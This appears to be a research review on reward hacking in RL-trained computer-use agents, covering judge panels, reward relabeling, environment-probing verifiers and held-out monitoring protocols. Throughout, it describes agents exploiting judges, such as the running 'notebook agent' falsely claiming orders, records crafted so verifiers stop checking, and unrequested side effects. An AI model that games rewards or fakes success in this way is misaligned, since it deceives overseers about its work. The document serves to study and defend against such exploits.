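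Measuring error correlation before training wouldn't be enough to tell whether the judges' majority decisions are reliable. Hossain and colleagues found that when errors are concentrated in a subgroup of judges, the measured correlation can fall even as majority decisions become less reliable.

The exposure formula from Lyu and colleagues gives a better starting point, with the panel's acceptance rate in place of a single judge's. The notebook agent made false claims in 6% of its attempts, and a single judge rewarded about 13 of them per round. If a reward requires all three judges on a panel to accept, and each independently accepts 90% of false claims, the panel still rewards about 10. If the claims fool only one of the judges, the number falls to about 0.5. Developers could estimate the panel's acceptance rate before training by showing it the agent's own false claims, if they had independent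 evidence of which claims were false.

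## Relabeling new trajectories and retraining the reward

Voting can't remove a mistake that every judge makes. Developers can instead look for the mistake in the agent's newest trajectories, relabel those trajectories, and retrain the reward on them. This keeps the reward's training data closer to the agent's current behavior. But it works only if the new labels are right, and the agent may find another mistake to exploit before the next round of labeling.

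### Why a fixed reward goes stale

Developers train a reward model on trajectories from the agents they have at the time. As training changes the agent, the agent produces trajectories unlike any in that data, so the reward model's accuracy on the old trajectories becomes a poor guide to its accuracy on the new ones.

A prompted judge has no such training set, but it too can do worse as agents improve. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models solve problems and then judge one another's solutions without access to the correct answers. As a judge, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of wrong mathematics solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Both rates come from the same set of problems, each of which every model had answered incorrectly at least once, so a difference in problems doesn't explain the gap. Weak models often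 contradicted themselves, while strong models tended to make one early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it.

A developer who tracked only precision could miss such a decline. Suppose the judge accepts 95% of correct solutions from both models, the weaker model succeeds 20% of the time, and the stronger one succeeds 70% of the time. Precision would rise from 43% to 73% because the stronger model produces fewer failures to accept. But *J* would fall from 0.63 to 0.12, leaving GRPO with less than a fifth of its former signal.

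These are two different models, not one model early and late in training, and neither had trained against the judge. So the result shows that a better agent's failures can be harder to detect, but it doesn't show how quickly a judge deteriorates during a training run. Gupta and Joshi suspect that fixed tests understate how often an agent in training triggers exploitable mistakes, but they found no direct measurement of this.

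*Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (2025) tracked a reward model's accuracy during training on mathematics and programming. Its method, PRIME, trains the reward model only on whether each complete answer was right, so a task checker can supply new labels after every batch. When the researchers froze a reward model, it started out highly accurate but gradually became less so as the agent changed. Reward models that they kept updating became more accurate.

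A frozen reward model can also make an agent worse. Choudhury trained one on 10,000 attempts at the household text game ALFWorld. The agent's success rate began falling after 400 steps of training against this model and dropped from 82% to 70%, while the learned reward kept rising. The game itself determined success, so this is clear evidence of overoptimization in an agent that acts over many steps.

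### The relabeling loop

A full round of relabeling has six steps:

1. Sample attempts from the current agent, including some that the reward accepted and some that it rejected.
2. Find out whether each attempt succeeded, using something other than the reward's own verdict.
3. Add the accepted failures to the training data as negative examples and the rejected successes as positive ones, and keep the older data.
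4. Retrain the reward model.
5. Test it on old and new cases that were not part of the retraining data.
6. Resume training the agent with the new reward.

In the notebook example, suppose the agent starts reporting orders that the shop never accepted. Labelers check the account's order history and mark these attempts as failures. They should also include real orders with similar closing messages. Otherwise the reward model could learn to reject the wording, and the agent would only need to rephrase the claim.

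Accepted attempts are the best place to look for false successes. If the agent makes false claims in 6% of attempts and the judge accepts 90% of those attempts, they make up about 14% of everything the judge accepts. A sample of 50 accepted attempts would contain about seven, while a random sample of 50 attempts would contain three. If the agent makes false claims in only 1% of attempts, 50 accepted attempts have a 28% chance of containing none, so labelers who check a small sample may miss the behavior until training has made it more common. Labelers still need some rejected attempts to notice if the reward has become too strict.

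The average reward can drop sharply after retraining even if the agent hasn't changed. When half of the notebook agent's attempts are false claims, its average reward is 0.63. If the retrained judge accepts only 5% of false claims and treats honest attempts as before, the average falls to 0.20. Developers therefore can't compare the learned reward across rounds and need to track true success instead.

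### Where the labels come from

Human labels are the most independent of the reward, but they are slow. The 1,019 labeled trajectories in *OSReward* took Sun, Cheng and colleagues roughly 800 hours of human work, or about 47 minutes each. At that rate, labeling the roughly 54,000 trajectories from the main training run in *OpenWebRL* would take over 42,000 hours. Labeling a hundred trajectories would take about 79 hours, which is feasible every round if the rounds are far apart.

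A stronger judge is much faster, but the retrained reward will learn that judge's mistakes. Its advantage over a weaker judge may also shrink as the agent improves, which is when developers need it most. Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4o with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as judges of mathematics solutions. As the model writing the solutions got stronger, both judges caught fewer wrong ones, and the gap between them narrowed.

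Retraining a judge on its own verdicts can make its mistakes worse. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of false claims. It then labels that 90% as successes in the new training data, and a classifier that gives the most likely label will learn to accept nearly all false claims. Training on this data can make the judge more consistent, but the data has no information that would correct its mistakes.

In *OpenWebRL*, Yang and colleagues used labels from a stronger judge, GPT-4.1, to train a distilled judge with 8 billion parameters. They trained it to reproduce GPT-4.1's reasoning as well as its verdicts. The two judges agreed on 89.8% of 500 trajectories taken from several stages of the agent's training. GPT-4o and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model agreed with GPT-4.1 less often.

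Sampling from several stages makes this a better test than one on early trajectories alone, but the average doesn't show whether agreement declined from stage to stage. For example, agreement of 95%, 93%, 91%, 88% and 82% at five successive stages would also average 89.8%. The 12,500 trajectories used to train the smaller judge were collected before it existed, so they can't include tricks that an agent learned by training against it. A second round of labeling could have revealed those tricks.

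Sun, Cheng and colleagues instead used agreement among several strong judges to train their own judge, OS-Shepherd. They collected about 322,000 verdicts on trajectories from many agents, varying the judge and the number of screenshots it received. They kept only the trajectories, about 85% of the total, on which the verdicts were nearly unanimous and none of the strongest judges dissented. This produced 96,600 training examples, with at most two from each trajectory. After training the judge to imitate these verdicts and their reasoning, they used reinforcement learning to improve its judgments of false successes.

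The table compares the 9-billion-parameter version with the model it started from, using the human labels in *OSReward*. *J* follows from the two recalls.

| Test set | Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| All trajectories | Success recall | 98.9% | 86.6% |
| | Failure recall | 59.9% | 86.0% |
| | *J* | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Hard cases | Success recall | 97.7% | 66.3% |
| | Failure recall | 14.1% | 57.6% |
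| | *J* | 0.12 | 0.24 |

The judge catches about four times as many of the hard failures as before, but it now rejects a third of the hard successes. Some of the change is because the judge became stricter. The rise in *J* shows that it also got better at telling successes from failures, though it is still weak on hard cases. A version with 35 billion parameters did only slightly better.

Like unanimous voting, filtering by agreement can't remove mistakes that all the judges share. It also discards disputed trajectories, which are often the ones a judge most needs to learn from. A human could label those and add them back.

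Neither project tests repeated relabeling. Yang and colleagues trained their judge once and kept it fixed while the agent trained. Sun, Cheng and colleagues tested theirs on finished trajectories. OS-Shepherd's main advantage for a relabeling loop is its low price, since 51,200 verdicts would cost about $68, compared with $4,000 from Claude Opus 4.8. But developers who use OS-Shepherd as the reward need another source of labels to correct it.

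### Updating the reward while the agent trains

Choudhury's ALFWorld experiments come closest to testing the full loop on an agent. The agent and its reward model each had 3 billion parameters. In each round, the agent made 10,000 new attempts, and the game recorded which ones succeeded. The reward model learned to predict how often attempts that passed through a given step succeeded. The agent then trained with this prediction as its reward, with a penalty for moving away from the policy it had at the start of the round.

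| Agent | Success on unfamiliar games |
|---|---|
| Before the first round | 64.9% |
| After one round | 73.9% |
| After two rounds | 85.8% |
| After three rounds | 88.1% |

Within each round, success rose and then leveled off, which Choudhury attributes to the agent exploiting the reward model outside its training data. Retraining the reward model on new attempts allowed further progress. But each round also added more training and changed the reference point for the penalty, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the new labels. Still, the plateaus suggest that more training against the old reward would have achieved little.

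PRIME provides a more direct comparison, with runs that differed only in whether the reward model kept learning. Updating the reward model gave more accurate rewards and better results. A reward model first trained on 500,000 extra examples from other models did worse than one that began as a copy of the agent's starting model. The researchers suspect that the extra examples differed too much from what the agent wrote. If so, a modest number of the agent's own trajectories may be more useful than a large collection from elsewhere. OS-Shepherd's training data comes from many agents, which suits a general judge but may suit a reward for one agent less well.

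*RL Tango* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train both a model that solves mathematics problems and a verifier that checks each step of its solutions. The verifier gets one update for every three solver updates, and earns reward when its overall verdict matches the known answer. The solver averaged 46.1% accuracy across five competition benchmarks with the verifier's help and 37.0% without it.

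At first, the verifier kept labeling every solution incorrect, which was usually right because most early solutions were wrong. The researchers fixed this by giving more weight to the rarer type of solution. If 10% of solutions are correct, each correct one counts three times as much as each incorrect one. A web agent's reward could likewise start rejecting every trajectory if developers kept adding failures it had accepted to the training data without enough real successes.

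The paper also reports an experiment with a frozen verifier on a simple task, joining the last letters of words. The solver ended up less accurate than one trained with no verifier. But the frozen verifier was inaccurate from the start, so the experiment shows the harm of a bad reward rather than of one that became inaccurate during training.

PRIME and *RL Tango* also rewarded the solver directly for correct final answers. In the main runs of *RL Tango*, the verifier's judgments had a weight of at most 10%, which fell to 0.1% during training, partly to limit exploitation. All three methods in this group relied on a checker or known answers for their labels. Their results support updating the reward when reliable labels are plentiful, but developers lack such labels on a live website. A discriminator can be retrained without success labels, but only because it measures resemblance to the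 experts rather than success.

### Why old recordings may not be enough

Developers could try to avoid the loop by recording an expert's verdicts once and training a verifier on the recordings. *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) proves that this can fail badly when the verifier checks an agent's work step by step and the agent reacts to its feedback. With the same number of examples, a verifier trained on recordings can wrongly accept bad steps more often than one that gets corrections on situations its own verdicts caused. The gap can be as large as a factor proportional to the VC dimension of the set of possible verifiers, which measures their flexibility as the largest number of cases they can label in every possible combination.

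The proof relies on one mistake leading to another. Suppose an expert always allows the notebook agent to reorder from the order history. The recordings then contain only sessions that continue from there. A verifier trained on them makes a small mistake and rejects this valid step, so the agent tries a reseller's site, which charges for a subscription. Because the expert never rejected the reorder, the recordings contain no examples of that site, and the verifier wrongly accepts the purchase.

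This is a worst case built to separate the two ways of learning. The agent in the proof adapts to feedback but isn't trained. Balcan and colleagues also show that recordings are enough if each task has only a few correct solutions and the developers have all of them, because they can then answer the verifier's queries without an expert. A short form with fixed fields may meet this condition, but a shopping task usually has many valid routes.

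### Forgetting, cycling and recovery

A reward model that learns only from the newest failures may forget the old ones. The agent can then return to a trick it had abandoned, and the two can keep repeating the same exploits and corrections. In *Escaping the Verifier*, this happened when the critic stopped retraining on old answers.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested how much old data matters in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They ran four rounds of RLHF on a small language model that writes single replies. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model compared pairs of the latest replies to 1,000 instructions, and a much smaller reward model learned from the comparisons.

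Repeating the process helped with every choice of training data. After one round, the gold reward fell below zero once the model had moved more than about 200 nats from its starting point. After four rounds, it stayed positive at large distances. Training on the comparisons from all rounds worked best. A sample of old and new comparisons, kept to the size of one round, was only slightly better than the newest comparisons alone. Much of the benefit of keeping all the comparisons therefore seems to have come from having more data, not from including examples of old mistakes. Gains became small after about three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

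Restarting each round from the original model was the most reliable option. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the latest model instead, it overoptimized again in the second round and never recovered. Starting partway between the two models helped on average but didn't fix the worst runs.

The notebook agent shows why recovery can be difficult. If it makes false claims in 99% of attempts and its honest attempts still succeed 20% of the time, only about 1 in 100 groups of five attempts contains a real success, so even a perfect new reward would have almost no successes to reinforce. Restarting avoids this problem, but it discards useful skills along with the habit of making false claims. It also takes a lot of compute, since Yang and colleagues report that their main run took about 300 GPU hours.

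Choudhury's agent started each round from its latest version and kept improving, possibly because each round ended around when success leveled off, before its success rate had fallen much. The tasks and training methods differed too much to confirm this, but saving frequent checkpoints would let developers return to a version from before the decline.

### How often to relabel

Researchers have used very different intervals:

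| Study | Task | Steps between reward updates | Source of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* | Mathematics and programming | 1 | Task checker |
| *RL Tango* | Mathematics | 3 | Known answers |
| Choudhury | ALFWorld | About 400 | The game's outcome |
| Wolf and colleagues | Single replies | 6,000 | Gold reward model |

These studies don't show how often it is best to retrain the reward, because their main comparisons don't vary the retraining interval on its own and a step involves different amounts of data in each study. The time that exploitation takes to appear doesn't give a best frequency either, since it ranged from under 170 steps in *AdvJudge-Zero* to about 400 in Choudhury's run. New exploits appeared quickly when Lyu and colleagues blocked old ones, so one round of corrections may not protect an agent for long.

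Developers could regularly label a small sample of new trajectories and retrain when the judge starts accepting a larger share of failures, rather than retraining at a fixed interval. With 100 labeled failures per check and a true acceptance rate of 20%, chance would typically move the measured rate by about 4 points, so a rise to 24% could easily be noise, but a rise to 35% would be easy to detect.

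Warning signs that take less effort to obtain are unreliable. Choudhury trained several reward models on different parts of the data, hoping their scores would diverge when the agent began to exploit one of them. Instead, all the scores kept rising as the agent got worse.

The best relabeling interval for a web agent also depends on the price of labels. Researchers could compare schedules on replica websites with a hidden checker, giving each run 1,000 labels. One run would use them all before training, another would use 100 every ten rounds, and a third would save them until the judge began catching a smaller share of failures. If the first run did as well as the others, the benefit would come from having more labels, and developers could skip the repeated relabeling and retraining.

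## Verification outside the reward: probing the environment and held-out checks

Developers can check a notebook order in the account's order history and use the result in two ways. A program can check the history after every attempt and set the reward from the result, which gives the agent better evidence to train on. In held-out verification, someone checks the history for a sample of attempts and keeps the results out of training, so that developers learn whether the reward still tracks success.

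A reward based on checking the order history is harder to fool than one based on the agent's closing message, but the agent can still learn to exploit the errors that remain. A held-out check also makes errors, but training doesn't push the agent toward them because the check doesn't affect the reward.

### Rewards that inspect the environment

*Agentic Reward Modeling* uses a second agent, VAGEN, to judge the first agent's attempt. VAGEN starts with the instruction, the last screenshot and a summary of what the first agent observed and did, without its plans or self-assessment. If this evidence is enough, VAGEN returns a verdict. Otherwise, it looks at earlier screenshots. If it is still unsure, it checks the computer directly by running commands or clicking through the interface.

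Probing the environment relies on tasks being easier to check than to do. For example, placing an order takes many steps, but checking it may only require looking at one page. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 in both roles, the agent completed 55.9% of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified, the corrected version of OSWorld, and the verifier agreed with the test scripts on 83.1% of the attempts. Comparing these figures overstates the verifier's advantage, since always answering "success" would have agreed with the scripts on 55.9% of attempts. The verifier's accuracy was 92.9% against human labels, which correct the scripts' wrong rejections. Removing its tools for interacting with the computer lowered agreement with the scripts by about 5 points.

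The researchers then used VAGEN as a reward to train a 7-billion-parameter agent with GRPO on about 6,000 synthetic desktop tasks, with 16 attempts at each. They repeated the training with other judges and used OSWorld-Verified's scripts to measure true success at the end. The first columns below compare each judge's verdicts with human labels on attempts by the same agent before training. The share of failures accepted is estimated from the published precision, recall and accuracy.

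| Source of reward | Successes accepted | Failures accepted | *J* | True success after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | – | – | 22.4% |
| DigiRL, which reads only the last screenshot | 52.9% | about 10% | 0.43 | Between 22.4% and 30.5% |
| The screenshot judge from *ZeroGUI* | 79.4% | about 10% | 0.69 | Between 22.4% and 30.5% |
| ProRe, an earlier probing system | 81.7% | about 9% | 0.73 | 30.5% |
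| VAGEN | 90.1% | about 5% | 0.85 | 34.3% |

VAGEN leads ProRe by about 14 of 361 tasks, and chance could explain part of that lead. The gain over the untrained agent is much too large for chance to explain.

Every reward in the comparison improved the agent, including the one that missed nearly half of all successes. This fits the theory of random errors, since all the judges had a positive *J*. It also means a judge doesn't have to inspect the environment to be worth training on. But the study compares only final scores, so it can't show whether the agents trained on weaker judges had begun to exploit them.

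*Interactive Reward Agent* (2026) uses a similar design. It first proposes the conditions a finished task must meet, then checks them with system commands, application tools and the graphical interface. An agent trained on its verdicts reached 34.0% on OSWorld. The two systems' scores are nearly identical, but their agents and training tasks may have differed, so the scores don't show that the systems are equally good.

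### Learning what to check and when to stop

VAGEN follows instructions on when to probe, while *VeriCUA* trains a small judge to decide. The judge turns the task instruction into a list of conditions and marks each as satisfied, violated or unresolved. It can send the unresolved ones to a separate model, the probe, which operates the live environment and reports back. The judge can use the probe at most twice before giving a verdict.

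Much of a judge's job is choosing a good check. If an agent had to add notes to every slide of a presentation, one slide without notes proves that it failed. The trained judge instructed the probe to look for such a slide, while GPT-5.4 instructed it to compare every slide and never reached a verdict.

The researchers trained the judge on OSWorld attempts whose outcome a task checker had recorded. Its reward depended on whether the verdict was right and whether the judge had used the probe:

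| Verdict | Without probing | After probing |
|---|---|---|
| Right | +1.0 | +0.7 |
| Wrong | −0.7 | −0.3 |
| Unresolved or invalid | −1.0 | −1.0 |

Let *q* be the probability that an immediate verdict would be right and *q*′ the probability that a verdict after probing would be right. The expected rewards are 1.7*q* − 0.7 and *q*′ − 0.3, so probing pays only if

$$q' > 1.7q - 0.4$$

Even a probe that would settle the matter for certain is worth running only when *q* is below about 82%. Skipping the probe above that level saves work on easy cases, but an agent could exploit this by producing a record convincing enough to keep the judge from looking further. VAGEN has the same weakness, because it stops as soon as the first evidence seems clear. Developers could reduce the risk by probing a random share of accepted attempts regardless of the judge's confidence.

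The trained 4-billion-parameter judge agreed with OSWorld's checkers 82.0% of the time, up from 73.7% before training. When it couldn't probe the environment, it agreed 74.1% of the time. With probing, its agreement averaged 74.1% across three benchmarks, compared with 68.7% for GPT-5.4 with examples in its prompt, and it used about half as many probe tokens. But on the web benchmark, WebArena-Verified, agreement was only 62.8%. A judge that rejected everything would score as high if 63% of those runs had failed, so this figure is weak evidence of whether the judge is usable for web agents.

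The effect on agents was positive but small. Out of 280 tasks, the untrained agent solved 123 at least once in four attempts. The same agent solved 127 after training on *ZeroGUI*'s judge, 128 with the untrained version of the new judge, and 132 with the trained one. The trained judge had also apparently learned from checkers on the same tasks the agent trained on, since the training tasks for both came from a pool of 280 OSWorld tasks. Developers whose tasks have no checkers wouldn't have this advantage.

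*VeriCUA* also compared the judge's verdicts with those of a hidden checker throughout the agent's training, which is rare. The trained judge agreed with the checker 81.4% of the time and the untrained one 77.8%, and the lead lasted into the second half of training. The trained judge's false-negative rate was 4.6% and at most 0.4% of its verdicts stayed unresolved, so most of its errors, at least 13% of all its verdicts, must have been false successes. The paper doesn't track false successes separately, although they are the errors an agent is most likely to exploit. The judge requested a probe only 4.3% of the time, so nearly all the rewards came from reading the record.

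### Reading the record more carefully

Developers can also improve a reward without touching the environment. *OS-Themis*, the system by Li and colleagues, divides the judging among four roles. A selector picks the steps that matter most and states what each should have achieved. A verifier compares the screens before and after each step. A reviewer then looks for missing or weakly supported steps and can send the work back, and a judge gives the final verdict. For the notebook order, the reviewer might flag the delivery date as unchecked.

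The reviewer makes the system stricter, as Li and colleagues intended, since they argue for precision. On their benchmark, it raised precision from 85.7% to 92.8% and lowered success recall from 88.4% to 82.3%. The calculated share of failures accepted fell from about 15% to 6%, so *J* rose slightly, from 0.74 to 0.76. The final judge was essential. Agents often make a mistake and recover, so when the system instead required every selected step to have gone perfectly, it recognized only 5% of successes.

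Using *OS-Themis* as the reward for phone agents raised their success on the AndroidWorld benchmark from 45.3% to 51.3% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 47.6% to 54.7% for an 8-billion-parameter model. With *ZeroGUI*'s judge, run on the same underlying model, the agents reached 46.1% and 51.7%. A longer run on 1,024 tasks brought the smaller model to 55.6%. But *OS-Themis* relies only on the agent's screenshots. Li and colleagues warn that an agent might find screens or actions that exploit gaps in the judges' reasoning.

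*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* focuses on the rubric, the list of criteria behind a verdict. The verifier writes the rubric before it reads the trajectory, since a model that does both at once tends to tailor the criteria to what the agent did. The criteria should be independent, so that the agent doesn't lose points several times for one early mistake, and they shouldn't include demands the user never made. For each criterion, the verifier selects the most relevant screenshots from the whole run. It scores the rubric once from the actions alone and again with the screenshots, which exposes claims that the screenshots contradict. A separate pass looks for side effects the user didn't ask for, such as a warranty added to the basket.

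The verifier also keeps two results apart. The process score measures how well the agent worked:

$$r_{\text{process}} = \frac{\text{points earned on applicable criteria}}{\text{points available on applicable criteria}}$$

The outcome is a yes-or-no judgment of whether the user got what they wanted. If a login wall stops an agent after it has found the right notebooks, the agent can earn full process points but still fail on outcome. On one web benchmark, an agent based on GPT-5 passed on process in 63.5% of attempts and on outcome in 39.9%.

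A process reward would therefore give credit to many attempts that left the user with nothing, and an agent could learn to stop at the first obstacle. The outcome is the safer reward. The process score can still help developers set aside attempts that failed through no fault of the agent. This is an inference from the design, because the paper tests the verifier only on finished trajectories and doesn't train an agent with it.

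### How a held-out check loses its independence

The same paper shows why it matters how often developers consult a set of labels. Its lead author revised the verifier over 32 experiments in three weeks, measuring each version on the same 140 labeled runs. On those runs, the final version accepted 1% of failures and rejected 32% of successes, compared with 8% and 31% on 106 runs that outside annotators had labeled.

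The rise from 1% to 8% looks like the result of tuning to the first set, but the outside runs may instead have been harder to judge. Two older judging methods, upgraded to the same underlying model but not tuned on the first set, also accepted many more failures on the outside set, with rates rising from 10% to 28% and from 7% to 26%. The 8% is still the better estimate for new tasks, because the outside runs weren't used to choose between designs.

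A held-out check loses its independence when developers use it to choose between versions of an agent, even if none of its labels enter the training data. Suppose ten checkpoints of an agent are equally good, and 50% of each one's accepted runs are real successes. If developers check 200 accepted runs from each, the measured rates will differ by chance, and the highest will be about 55%. Reporting that rate would overstate the chosen checkpoint's precision by about 5 points. The same sample would give an unbiased estimate if the developers had chosen the checkpoint for a reason unrelated to the sample.

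Training on the checkers' labels is worse, because the agent or the reward model can learn the checkers' mistakes. If developers retrain the reward on failures they found in a held-out sample, those runs become training data, and the developers need to draw new runs for the check. Even using the check to decide when to stop training lets some information from it influence the choice of agent. Developers therefore need one held-out set for monitoring and another that they open only once, after choosing the final agent.

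### A protocol for monitoring training

A workable protocol combines checked samples of accepted runs with tasks that have real checkers, because each covers a weakness of the other. The samples come from the real tasks but take a lot of work to check, while the tasks with real checkers are easy to rerun but may differ from the tasks the agent is meant for.

Before training, developers choose a list of task instructions and keep it out of the training tasks. At regular intervals, the current agent attempts these tasks, the training judge accepts or rejects each run, and people check a random sample of the accepted runs. Where possible, they check the state of the environment, such as the order history, as well as the record of the run. The list should stay the same throughout training, because a change in task difficulty would also change the judge's precision (the share of accepted runs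 that actually succeeded).

Human reviewers should judge each run before they see the judge's verdict. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, outside annotators first judged runs on their own and then read the verifier's reasoning. They changed 16.6% of their outcome judgments, nearly always from success to failure. Many of these changes were probably corrections, since the verifier had found failures they had missed. But reviewers who read the verdict first may also adopt its mistakes. Recording their judgments both before and after they read it preserves an independent label while still letting them correct what they missed.

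If *n* runs are checked and a share *P* of them are real successes, the 95% margin of error is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{P(1-P)}{n}}$$

For 200 runs and a share of 50%, this gives ±7 points. The last column below uses 47 minutes per trajectory, the time human labeling took in *OSReward*.

| Runs checked | Margin at 50% | Margin at 80% | Chance of including an exploit present in 1% of accepted runs | Hours of work |
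|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±14 points | ±11 points | 39% | 39 |
| 200 | ±7 points | ±6 points | 87% | 157 |
| 800 | ±3.5 points | ±3 points | Over 99% | 627 |

Two hundred is a reasonable compromise, because halving the margin of error would take four times the work. Looking up an order in an account should also take much less than 47 minutes.

The notebook agent shows what such a sample could detect. As its false claims spread, these quantities change:

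| Share of false claims | Attempts accepted | Precision | Attempts that succeed and are accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 36% | 53% | 18.8% |
| 10% | 41% | 42% | 17.1% |
| 50% | 63% | 15% | 9.5% |

With 200 runs checked each time, precision must fall by more than about 10 percentage points for the drop to be distinguishable from chance. It has fallen that far when false claims reach about 10% of attempts. By then, true success has fallen by less than 2 percentage points and the average reward has risen only slightly, so tracking either one would not have revealed the problem. Collecting 200 accepted runs would take about 560 attempts at the start of training and fewer later.

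A fall in precision is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove the agent is getting worse, since real successes may be rising. Multiplying precision by the acceptance rate gives the last column, which shows whether accepted successes are falling. As in relabeling, developers should also check a few rejected runs.

Tasks with real checkers provide the other half of the evidence. Li and colleagues reserved 64 such tasks for validation in their main training runs, relying mainly on a rule-based evaluator and tracking their own system's reward alongside it. If developers record both verdicts on the same attempts, they can measure how many failures the judge accepts at every stage of training without any human work. With one attempt at each of 64 tasks, the margin of error at 50% success is ±12 points. Four attempts at each task would reduce it to between ±6 and ±12 points, depending on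 how much the outcome varies within a task.

Developers should also write down the stopping rule before training starts. A reasonable rule would pause training in either of these cases:

- Precision has fallen by more than 10 points since the first check, and a second, fresh sample confirms it.
- Success on the checker tasks has fallen by more than its margin of error while the judge's reward on the same attempts has risen.

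The second sample guards against false alarms, which become more likely as checks are repeated. If each check has a 2.5% chance of showing such a fall by accident, ten independent checks have a 22% chance of at least one false alarm. After a confirmed alarm, developers can return to the last checkpoint that passed and repair the reward before continuing. None of the studies of web agents tests a complete protocol of this kind, so the thresholds are based on statistics rather than experience.

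### How far real checkers can reach

How much developers need learned rewards depends partly on how many tasks they can equip with checkers, and coding agents now do much of the checker writing. In *CUA-GYM*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) generated 32,112 tasks with checkers across 16 desktop applications and 94 imitation websites.

For each task, one coding agent builds the starting state and an example of the finished state. A second agent writes the checker from the task description and can't read the first agent's scripts, because otherwise the checker might test whether the environment matches those scripts instead of whether the task was done. The checker must score the finished state 1 and the starting state 0, and an automatic scan rejects shortcuts such as giving credit just because a file exists. Later filters removed about 4,400 tasks that had passed this stage, including some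 that a strong agent couldn't solve.

Scoring two states correctly is a limited test of a checker. In the notebook example, a checker that checked only for an order of two notebooks would pass this test but also accept an order with delivery on Monday. Adding near misses, such as an order with the wrong delivery date or a basket without a payment, would test the checker on the failures an agent is likely to produce.

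Training on these tasks raised a 35-billion-parameter model's success on OSWorld-Verified from 54.5% to 62.1%, and a 397-billion-parameter model's from 62.2% to 72.6%. On WebArena, whose sites weren't used in training, the gains were smaller, at 3.7 and 2.0 points. Wang, Lu and colleagues never saw the reward keep rising while success fell. Their largest runs used a single random seed each, so they don't show how reliably this holds.

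Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *OpenComputer*, built checkers for 1,000 tasks in 33 real desktop applications. The checkers read the applications' databases, saved files and internal interfaces, which often contain facts that no screenshot shows. To find faults in the checkers, the researchers ran a strong agent on about 15 practice tasks per application and compared the checkers' results with a language model's verdict on each condition. When a checker seemed to be at fault, a coding agent repaired it and retested it on the same final state. The finished checkers agreed with people more closely than a language-model judge did, especially when success depended on details inside the application.

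The repaired checkers aren't fully independent of the language model, since its verdicts guided the repairs. If both miss the same condition, the comparison reveals nothing. Two other choices would matter if developers used these checkers to monitor training:

- The score is the share of conditions met, so unfinished work can earn a lot. GPT-5.4 completed 68.3% of the tasks but had an average score of 88.4%, which means its failed attempts averaged about 0.63. A held-out check should count only complete successes.
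- The system tries to save the user's work after the agent stops, in applications where saving matters. An agent that forgot to save could therefore pass, and this kind of early stopping would go unnoticed.

Checkers cannot fully verify some tasks. Wang, Lu and colleagues say that their imitation sites leave out logins, connections to third-party services, slow networks and rare server failures. A checker on such a site can confirm that the agent filled in a payment form, but not that a real bank would have accepted the card. For open-ended requests, such as choosing a good gift, a program can test only firm conditions like the price limit.

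### Costs and effects that no screen shows

Probing every attempt takes a lot of computing resources. The *Agentic Reward Modeling* experiment required 96,000 verdicts, for 6,000 tasks with 16 attempts each. VAGEN took an average of 15.3 steps to verify an attempt by the same agent before it was trained. At that rate, verifying every attempt would take about 1.5 million steps. VAGEN read fewer screenshots per verdict than *ZeroGUI*'s judge and wrote about 25% more text, so much of the extra overhead probably comes from keeping each environment running while the verifier works.

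| Method | Main cost | Errors likely to remain |
|---|---|---|
| Probing after each attempt | Many steps in a live environment | Convincing records that end the check early, and state the probe can't reach |
| Closer reading of the record | Several model calls per attempt | Anything the screenshots and actions don't show |
| Generated checkers | Building and testing each environment | Conditions nobody wrote down, and differences from the real site |
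| People checking a sample | Minutes to an hour per run | Rare exploits, and hidden effects if they see only the record |

Probing can also damage the evidence. A verifier that clicks through a shop might change the basket or place an order itself. *Agentic Reward Modeling* therefore recommends giving such verifiers read-only access and running them in isolated environments. On a live site, the verifier can then do little more than look at the pages it can reach.

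Side effects are the hardest to catch. If the agent orders the two notebooks but also cancels an older order, the confirmation page still looks perfect, and a checker that reads only the new order would accept the run. The imitation sites in *CUA-GYM* can list every difference between the state before and after an attempt, so a checker there could reject changes nobody asked for. A real shop doesn't provide such a list, so a verifier would have to guess where to look.

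Even a complete comparison of states can miss harm done during the task. An agent that deletes a document and retypes it may leave the same text but destroy the earlier versions. Wang, Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their checkers can't tell such a sequence from a clean edit. Detecting it requires a log of what the agent did to the environment, which developers can record on a replica but usually can't obtain from someone else's website.
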